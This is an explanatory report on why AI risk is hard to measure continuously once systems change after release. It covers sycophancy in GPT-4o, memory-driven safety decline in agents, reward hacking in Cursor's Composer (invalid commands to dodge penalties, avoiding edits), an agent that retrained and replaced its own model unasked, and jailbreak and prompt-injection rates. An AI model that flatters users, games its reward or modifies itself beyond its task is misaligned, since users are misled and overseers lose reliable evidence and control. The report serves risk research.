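# Why continuous quantitative risk measurement is hard for AI systems that change after deployment

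## What it means to measure an AI system's risk continuously

Measuring an AI system's risk continuously means estimating how much harm the system is likely to cause, and updating that estimate for as long as people use it. Before release, AI companies test a new model (the trained network that produces the answers) with fixed sets of questions, pay people to attack it, and publish scores. Those scores describe one version of the model under test conditions. After release, the provider keeps changing the product, and users make requests that no tester thought of. Some products also store notes on earlier conversations and answer differently because of them. The European Union's AI Act allows for this in its definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

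Risk should be measured for the whole deployed system as users meet it, which includes the model and its prompts, settings, tools, filters, memory and product interface. Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy such systems, that a language model with good test scores may still have a tool attached that moves money and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality.

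### Risk as expected loss

Risk, on the usual definition, combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a mathematical design for tracking a system's risk while it runs, write this as an expected loss. Imagine a list of every outcome ω that could follow from using the system. Each outcome has a probability p(ω) and a loss L(ω), a number that is zero when nobody comes to harm and grows with the harm. Risk is the average loss, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

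R = E[L] = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a loss of $5,000 adds $5 to the sum. The AI Act also defines risk in terms of probability and severity, but it does not specify how to combine them. Multiplying them and adding the results is one of several ways to do so. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that different readings of the definition, especially of the word "combination", can lead to different results under the Act.

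The probabilities depend on which version is running, who uses it and what for. All of these can change, so R has to be defined for a specific period. R_t denotes the expected harm over period t, which will be one day in what follows. R_t is harder to measure than to define, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their own monitor does not directly observe R, the loss L or the probabilities p.

An expected loss, even one known exactly, can be small while a catastrophe remains possible. For high-consequence harms, Srivastava therefore wants a stress scenario alongside it: a severe but plausible event, with its assumptions listed and no probability attached, to see whether the organisation could withstand it. Units are a second problem, because Banerjee and Raju's L puts every kind of harm on one scale, which whoever runs the system has to supply. Srivastava allows sums only for harms with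 a natural unit, such as money, hours of outage or persons affected, and refuses to price the rest so that they can be included. This caution seems right, because a single R_t that combines refunds with injuries depends heavily on how somebody chose to weigh one against the other. It is safer to keep a separate R_t for each kind of harm.

### The four factors

An invented example helps to fix the quantities. Suppose an assistant holds 10 million conversations a day. In 1 of every 10,000 it fails, in some sense that its provider has defined, say by giving dangerous medical advice. Experts label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day as failures or not, and the provider ships an update every two weeks. The assistant's risk from these failures on day t is then

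R_t = N_t × f_t × h_t × s_t

where N_t is the number of conversations, f_t the failure rate, h_t the probability that a failure leads to harm, and s_t the average severity of the harm when it does.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) derives the last three factors as the expected loss per decision. Multiplying by N_t turns a loss per conversation into a loss per day. This works even when failures cluster, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent, although clustering greatly affects the loss on the worst day. The formula is true by definition and predicts nothing until someone estimates its four terms, some of which are much harder to estimate than others.

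**The number of uses** is in the provider's logs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI systems, also uses severity × probability × usage as the core of its pricing formula, with usage ideally taken directly from call volumes or similar records. Usage matters because small risks can add up. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* gives the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly. The risk looks low per post but may be high over many posts. Similarly, if the assistant fails once in 10,000 uses, 10 million uses a day would produce about 1,000 failures a day.

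**The failure rate** is visible only through a sample, because somebody has to read a conversation to know whether it was a failure. The experts read 1,000 of 10 million conversations, or 0.01%. The number of failures they should expect to find is

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a day

which is one failure every ten days. Over those ten days the assistant has failed about 10,000 times. On roughly nine days out of ten the experts find nothing at all, and they have done nothing wrong. Their sample is random, and the example even grants them perfect judgment.

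A few days without a failure put only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. Srivastava gives the standard bound: with no failures in 2,995 independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The experts get about that many trials in three days, so if they find no failures, they can rule out a rate ten times the real one, but not one much lower than that. Over the two weeks between updates, they expect to find 1.4 failures and have about a one-in-four chance of finding none. A version can therefore cause some 14,000 failures and be replaced before any of them appears in the labels.

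**The probability of harm given a failure** is even harder to measure. A user may ignore the bad advice, check it with a pharmacist, or follow it and be fine. Srivastava and Sah call this probability unobservable and propose a substitute, the probability that the system's faulty output gets executed. The two are equal if every executed failure does harm. That is a reasonable approximation for automated trading, where their main case is Knight Capital, a firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after faulty software began placing orders. The approximation is poor for a chat assistant, because users decide whether to act on what they read and the provider usually can't see what they do.

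The Knight Capital case also shows how easily the formula can be filled in with numbers that nobody measured. Srivastava and Sah take the $440 million loss, assume a 0.9 probability of harm given failure and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98. This treats a loss that happened as an expected loss. Because the calculation starts from a day when the software failed, it is not evidence of how often such software fails.

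**Severity** becomes known late, if at all, through complaints, claims and incident reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests using red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, to set an upper bound by finding the most sensitive data anyone can get the system to reveal. That gives a worst case to plan for, but s_t is an average. Past insurance claims would give averages, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that tables built from them will go out of date quickly when the technology changes this fast.

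The provider can observe one of the four factors every day and estimate a second from a small daily sample. It needs evidence from outside the system to estimate the other two.

The product also omits harm that occurs without a failure, because Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires one. In *R-BED*, Srivastava drops that assumption and adds two separate routes to harm. A system can do damage while behaving exactly as its designers intended, and a person can misuse it. Each route needs its own term in the total, and no loss should be counted twice. The misuse term is especially hard to keep current because it includes the probability that somebody tries to misuse the system, and people adjust their attempts to the defences they meet.

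### Testing, monitoring and estimating

Testing, monitoring and risk estimation are different activities, though people often speak of them as one. Testing before release means running a system on inputs the tester chose. Monitoring after release means gathering information about the system in use. Estimating risk means using information from both to put a probability and a severity on harm.

European regulation treats them separately. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments for providers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced of these models, has separate measures for evaluating a model, modelling the risk, estimating the risk and monitoring after release. Only the estimation measure requires providers to give the probability and severity of harm, and they may use a word such as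 "moderate" instead of a number. To assess risk "continuously" under the code, signatories carry out lighter evaluations between full assessments, at trigger points defined, for example, by elapsed time or computing power. They also monitor their models after release and take account of serious incidents. A provider could meet all these requirements without producing a running figure for risk, R_t.

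*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, defines post-deployment monitoring broadly. It includes "any type of measurement", potentially continuous, that takes place once a system is at least partly operational, such as tracking, evaluation and data collection. The report covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes wider economic trends and indicators for society as a whole. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service is consistent), human factors (whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality), security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts.

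Rao and colleagues built these categories from three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and from a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team coded excerpts from the papers in the same way. The categories are a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, including cost, staffing, poor visibility into systems and measuring effects on society, but the study did not test which methods work.

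Much of the monitoring that falls under this definition, such as tracking server downtime or surveying users about the quality of answers, does not bear directly on R_t. Rao and colleagues list the role of monitoring within risk management, and how often it should happen, among their open questions. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The provider of the invented assistant replaces the system every two weeks, so in practice an estimate has to be ready well within that time to describe the version people are using. An estimate that takes a month to compile averages over two or three versions and may not describe any of them accurately.

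Comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis would link monitoring to risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after release as this comparison and names three kinds of information for it: how firms integrate and use the model, how people use the applications built on it, and what impacts and incidents follow. In the formula, usage records supply N_t and some of the information needed for f_t, but only the impact and incident data bear directly on h_t and s_t.

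### Why a score or an alarm is not yet a risk figure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A higher score alone does not show whether risk has risen or fallen. Suppose the assistant's next version scores 94% on a medical benchmark where the last one scored 90%. If the benchmark questions resemble what users ask, the failure rate in real conversations may well have fallen. But a better assistant also attracts more users, which raises N_t, and people who trust it more may check its answers less, which raises h_t.

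*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats benchmark performance as a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity from which analysts infer risk, which nobody can observe. Analysts first estimate a baseline, the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how a given score should shift the factors in the model, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, and a simulation combines their judgments into a distribution over the total risk. Analysts rely on expert judgment because they lack better evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that, ideally, they would test each step of a harmful scenario in nearly real conditions or use the record of past incidents, but it finds the realistic tests intractable and the record too sparse.

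Alarms have a different gap, which is that they can detect a change without measuring the expected harm. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the system's behaviour, or in the relation between behaviour and harm, and the simplest drift alarms watch only the inputs. In exam season, the assistant may receive so much algebra homework that the alarm correctly goes off, even though the risk of dangerous medical advice has probably fallen. An alarm on the failure rate is more relevant to risk, but it shows only that the rate has crossed a threshold, not how much harm to expect. Banerjee and Raju make a related criticism of existing monitors, which detect that risk is too high without estimating where it comes from. Their own design would trace the risk to the data, the hardware or the model, but they acknowledge that someone must still specify or calibrate the harm before its ratings can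 be used in practice.

Harm can also rise without triggering an alarm. Suppose a pharmacy chain starts using the assistant to answer help-desk questions. The share of bad answers stays at 1 in 10,000, but more of them reach people who already have the pills. A monitor that tracks the failure rate would show no change while R_t rose.

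## How a system's risk changes after release

In the pharmacy example, risk rises while the assistant stays the same. More often the system changes too. Providers retrain the model or alter the software around it, customers connect it to tools, some products store notes from past sessions, and a few keep training on what their users do. Users and attackers also learn what they can use the system for. Any of these changes can alter the failure rate f_t, the probability h_t that a failure does harm, or both. Providers can be slow to notice when a change makes the product worse. In the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have documented, such changes stayed live for between four days and nearly five weeks.

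### The provider retrains the model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the tests that the update had passed.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. Each involved new post-training, which adjusts a trained model by rewarding some responses over others. Teams test many small adjustments separately, combine them, and evaluate the combined model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI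 believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed question sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It ran safety evaluations, which focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model by hand. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said it felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the offline and A/B results.

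A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because the test scored the model on whether people liked it, and people often like agreeable responses. For failures that people like, such as sycophancy, the metric can improve as f_t gets worse. The offline evaluations did not cover sycophancy, so they gave no estimate of its failure rate.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so outsiders had to detect the change themselves. By Sunday the company could tell from usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In under a week, users had gone from the old model to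 the new one, then to the new one with revised instructions, and back to the old one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its statements how many people were harmed, so h_t and s_t for those days remain unknown.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to block launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. The new evaluations should help detect sycophancy in future models. But if a model fails in a way that nobody has thought to define, staff unease may again be the only warning, and that is hard to quantify.

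### The provider changes what surrounds the model

A provider can also change a system without retraining anything. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding assistant Claude Code and related products in March and April 2026.

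| Change | Live | Days until fix | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing of requests to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Server misconfiguration that corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | Three models; share not given |
| Compiler bug in the choice of the next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | About 18 | Claude Haiku 3.5, probably others; share not given |
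| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | Most users kept the default |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | Sessions resumed after an idle hour |
| New word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | Three models; share not given |

The routing fault shows how a serious problem can hide in an average. Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. If a share q of requests fails at the rate f_bad and the rest at the rate f_ok, the overall failure rate is

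f = (1 − q) × f_ok + q × f_bad

Anthropic does not say how much more often misrouted requests failed, but if they failed ten times as often as other requests, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall failure rate by only 7%, which is easy to mistake for noise. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the misrouted share, which peaked at 16% two days later. On the same assumption, the overall failure rate would then have been 2.4 times its normal level.

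About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some people had a far worse product than the average suggested. The failure rate in those weeks also depended on where customers bought access to Claude Sonnet 4. Misrouting was much rarer through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

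Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The company's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Such controls are worth having, but they can block access to the conversations needed to estimate f_t.

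The 2026 changes passed a different set of checks. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, after its tests showed that this slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users told the company they would rather have higher intelligence and longer waits, but most of them kept the default even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it.

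A bug in Claude Code deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept clearing it at every turn, so the assistant had less and less record of why it had chosen its course. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several layers of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug occurred only in sessions that had gone stale, so a test that starts a fresh session every time would never trigger it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

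The prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing revealed no problem with these limits. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Both postmortems are a company's account of its own mistakes. They concern the quality of answers and do not show that dangerous answers became more common. They are good evidence for the narrower claim that a well-resourced provider can degrade its system for weeks without changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and without its own tests detecting the problem.

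### Users add tools and computing time

A customer can also make a system more capable by turning up its reasoning effort. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this a non-model gain, meaning an improvement in capability that does not come from training the underlying model. The paper distinguishes three kinds that already matter: inference gains from more computing time per task, systems gains from better surrounding software, and asset gains from resources that the developer lacks, such as classified data.

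Repeated attempts are the simplest inference gain. If one attempt at writing a working cyberattack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker can check each result, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of a hundred will succeed 87% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a test report that gives only the 2% omits how the chance of success depends on the number of attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite an open model with only 4 billion parameters (learned weights) that performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, once researchers applied a new way of using computation on each question.

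System-level gains come largely from scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work into steps, tool calls and checks. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues say it was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. They also note that a scaffold, unlike a proprietary model, spreads freely once people know how to build it.

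*Position* collects examples but does not measure how much capability comes from outside the model. It acknowledges that most systems built on frontier models do not advance what those models can do, and it calls for better metrics. It also considers the objection that the quality of the base model may remain the main constraint, which may well be true of AI progress over several years. This matters less for the risk of a released system, because the weights do not change between updates, so any capability gained in that time has to come from outside them. A provider can at least see the requests if it serves the model itself, but it may see none of them if it has published the weights.

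### The system accumulates memory

Some agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, save notes on past work and consult them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety. They had SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of software-repair tasks for three rounds while distilling strategies from its own attempts. They then gave it requests for harmful code from a separate benchmark, RedCode-Gen.

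Before the practice, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests, and its attack success rate (the share of requests on which the attack worked) was 0.6%. With the distilled strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate was 20.6%. In the remaining 25%, it neither refused nor produced a successful attack. The agent had only practised repairing software, and nobody had attacked its memory or altered its weights.

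One possible explanation is that the later test put more text in front of the model, since long inputs can degrade a model's behaviour whatever they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this with their own agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They ran seven models with published memory systems and filled the memories only with harmless tasks, such as navigating websites and doing simulated household chores. Attack success rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, which gives harmful tasks to agents that use a web browser, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other increases were slight, such as Qwen3-8B's rise from 56.6% to 58.4% on Agent-SafetyBench.

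As a control, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and padded the system instructions to the same length. The attack success rate for GPT-4o on BrowserART was 37% at the start, 51% with memories and 38% with padding, so the content of the memories, rather than the added length, caused the rise, at least for these agents. In cases that had changed from safe to unsafe, they found that the memories mostly recorded how to get things done and seldom when to hold back. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe. Storing refusals of harmful tasks largely prevented the rise in attack success, but the agents then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

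The decline can be sudden. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. A trend fitted to the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the collapse. With only ten test queries, the exact curve deserves little weight, but an agent could plausibly come to treat one well-rated mistake as a precedent.

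Agents can store tools and procedures as well as notes. Shao and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to improve a coding workflow over 20 iterations, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final workflow, which generated three solutions and selected one, looked innocuous. But the selection step tended to favour more detailed solutions, and added detail can make a response to a harmful request more harmful.

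Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, extended the work to eleven newer models. Their design, taken from the earlier study, used 40 hand-built cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new query. An answer counted as unsafe if it sought good ratings at the expense of the user or the business. Adding the histories raised GPT-5.2's unsafe rate from 0% to 100% in customer service, from 40% to 100% in sales and from 0% to 50% in medicine, while its rate in finance stayed at 0%. Nine other models had higher unsafe rates in all four fields when the histories were included. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% throughout.

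These percentages are less precise than they look, because there seem to have been only ten cases per field, so one case moves a rate by ten points. The report shares several authors with *Your Agent May Misevolve*, so it is not an independent replication. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record here, but attack success against it rose on all three benchmarks in tests by Zhao and colleagues, so passing one memory test is evidently weak evidence that a model will pass another. Warnings in the prompt helped unevenly. They brought GPT-5.2's unsafe rate down to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service, and they coincided with a 20-point increase in the unsafe rate in sales for two other models.

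The same report contains the best evidence that an agent's risk can also fall after release. Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then tested four models on 30 web pages with planted malicious instructions, using the original core instructions and then a set that one of the agents had rewritten. For every model, fewer attacks succeeded with the rewritten set. The largest drop was from 16 successful attacks to 10, for Qwen3-32B, and the smallest was by one. The likely reason is that the agents had been reading about safety, which 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed. Experience can apparently make an agent more or less vulnerable to attack, depending on what that experience contains.

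None of these studies tested the memory feature of a commercial assistant with real users, so their numbers can't be assumed to apply to one. The agents ran on research frameworks, mostly in simulated settings, and for up to 800 steps in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Commercial providers can filter or delete what their products store, or screen the answers. The 20.6% is also a share of deliberately harmful requests, which may be a tiny fraction of real traffic, so it is not an estimate of f_t for any commercial product. There is much less evidence from commercial products. OpenAI reported after the GPT-4o episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The laboratory results do give reason to doubt that a failure rate measured with an empty memory still holds when the memory is full.

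### One system becomes a population of systems

When each user has a separate memory, two people who open the same product on the same day are using different deployed systems. Write f_i for the failure rate that user i meets and n_i for that user's number of conversations. The provider's overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

f_t = Σ (n_i / N_t) × f_i

This is the routing formula again, with users in place of servers. Take the invented assistant, with its 10 million conversations a day. Suppose that 99% of them still fail at the original rate of 1 in 10,000, while the other 1% belong to users whose stored history has pushed the rate to 1 in 100. The overall rate is

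0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. The average has doubled, and half of all failures now fall on 1% of the conversations. The experts who read 1,000 random conversations a day will see about ten from this group and should expect to find 0.1 failures among them. It would take them a long time to notice that the average had moved, and longer to find out for whom.

The average can mislead even more about harm. Suppose a failure leads to harm 1% of the time for most users but 10% of the time in the badly affected group, perhaps because people who have confided in an assistant for months are more likely to act on what it tells them. The large group then has about 10 harmful failures a day and the small one about 100, for a total of 110. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average probability of harm across all conversations gives about 22. The formula for R_t still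 holds if h_t is averaged over failures, which makes it 5.5% here, but a study of typical users would put it near 1%.

A test on a new account measures the system without the memories it has built up for long-standing users. Testers could use copies of real accounts, including their memories, but this would require handling people's private histories. Controls like those that slowed Anthropic's engineers exist to restrict such access. It may also be hard to determine what an agent has stored. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents kept what they had learned in six forms, including log files, program code and their own core instructions.

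### The weights keep learning in use

Most released models do not yet learn from use by changing their weights. Goemans and colleagues describe current models as largely static, because training a network on new tasks tends to erode its skill at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. According to Gradient Flow's 2026 newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

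The clearest exception is Composer, the model in the coding tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS, a machine-learning course), describes how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version and converts them into rewards based, for example, on whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied reply. It then adjusts all the weights, checks the new version for regressions on its own evaluations, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

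At that pace, a provider could release 67 versions in the two weeks between releases of the invented assistant. Experts who label 1,000 conversations a day would label about 200 per version. Each version is still fixed, and Cursor tests it before release, so Composer does not change in the middle of a conversation.

Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. None of these results measures safety. They also report two cases of reward hacking, in which training favours behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted. In the first, Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts carried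 no penalty. In the second, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

The broken commands are a particular problem for risk measurement because they removed failures from the data. Anyone who had computed a failure rate from the same filtered examples would have seen it fall. Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark and that each hack amounts to a bug report. This is plausible for coding, where a user soon finds out whether a program runs, but in the GPT-4o episode users rewarded the failure itself.

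Researchers have gone further than the products. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model directly on what people write back. For each token y_i of an answer, they compare its probability given the conversation x with its probability when the model also sees the user's next message o:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

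Here π is the model's probability and y_<i is the answer up to that point. If the follow-up makes a token look like a mistake, A_i is negative and training makes that token less likely. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answer quality, from 49.3 to 51.9, with no loss on the other benchmarks tested. The method can also adapt a model to an individual, though the paper shows this only with simulated users. The paper also proves, under idealised assumptions, that the method maximises the satisfaction of the person in the conversation. This is useful if the person wants correct code, but worrying if they want agreement, because the model would learn to agree with them.

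Self-training can make a model less safe even without users. Shao and colleagues tracked two small models through 200 steps of training on tasks the models had set themselves, and found that safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse they saw with memory. A round of safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss in the one model they tried it on.

Other research tries to keep the released version recoverable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is that it loses its certification, since every test report refers to one exact file. Their method stores new knowledge in the rounding gaps of a compressed model, so that the original file can be restored bit for bit. They note that the updated model behaves differently and that the original's validation does not carry over to it. Downes (2026) reports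 in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that in November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a 27-billion-parameter model that can adjust its own weights. They tested it by having it repair a deliberately broken version. Agents may also modify their own models without being asked. In controlled experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent on a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model it was running on.

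By late 2026, at least one widely used product was learning in use, through frequent retraining of a single central model. Separate weights for each user and models that revise their own weights as they work were still at the research stage. If these reach products, the systems described above will differ from one another in their weights as well as their memories.

### Users and attackers adapt

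Risk can also change because people change what they ask for. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. A system's overall failure rate is an average across kinds of use, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer in 1 of 1,000 requests for personal advice and in 1 of 20,000 other requests. If advice grows from 1% to 5% of conversations, the overall failure rate rises by 64%, even though the system answers each type of question as well as before. A test set that still contains 1% advice questions would miss the increase. The harm could grow faster than the failure rate, because bad advice about a marriage or a medication may do more damage than a badly written email.

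Attackers deliberately adapt by looking for the methods that work best. Suppose there are ten known ways to trick a model into helping with a crime. Nine work 1% of the time and one works 30% of the time. A tester who tries them equally often will report a success rate of 3.9%. Once attackers find the most effective method and share it, their success rate approaches 30%, even though the model hasn't changed. If the provider then blocks that method, the rate falls until somebody finds another, so a measured success rate depends on what attackers currently know as well as how strong the defences are.

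New products attract new kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 posts on Moltbook and found that an average of 12.7% concerned attacks. The most common type was prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that an agent will read. Attackers also build on the products. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025. A provider that tested only the assistant it shipped would not have tested that system, because the attackers had not yet built it.

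## How long a test result stays valid

Suppose the provider of the invented assistant measures a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in January and still quotes it in June. The figure holds in June only if the deployed system, including its prompt, filters and stored memory, behaves as it did in January and people still use it for similar things. A change in use alone can invalidate a result. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, give the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The accuracy of its model for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. *AI Impermanence* also notes that early methods of assessing AI systems were built on the assumption that neither the data nor the model would change afterwards.

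The provider can check most of this, because it has the logs and the release history. Its customers, auditors and regulators usually have only a model's name and the answers to requests they send to that name through an API (the interface by which one program calls another). Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period over which it accurately describes what the audited name returns. To find out whether that period has ended, an outsider can test for changes, read what the provider publishes, or repeat the audit.

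### Testing for changes from outside

Running a benchmark every few hours gets expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper signal. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the answer. The method is to send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these logarithms.

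Even an unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time, because servers process requests in batches and spread them across different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. They collect N replies in each of two periods and average the log probability of each token i within each period, which gives a_i and b_i. If a token is missing from the short list in one reply, they give it the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the average gap over all n tokens that appeared:

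S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, the test pools the 2N replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recomputes S. If only 1% of the random splits give an S at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The method was tested on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open models, with N = 10. S was larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one example. Testing one endpoint (one model at one provider) every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Asking 100 algebra questions every hour instead would cost $332 a year and detect changes slightly less well.

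Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They had no record of when changes occurred, so they flagged a suspected change only when S between one day's replies and the next exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They tracked some endpoints for only part of the period, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, so the average rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect them to be especially stable. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

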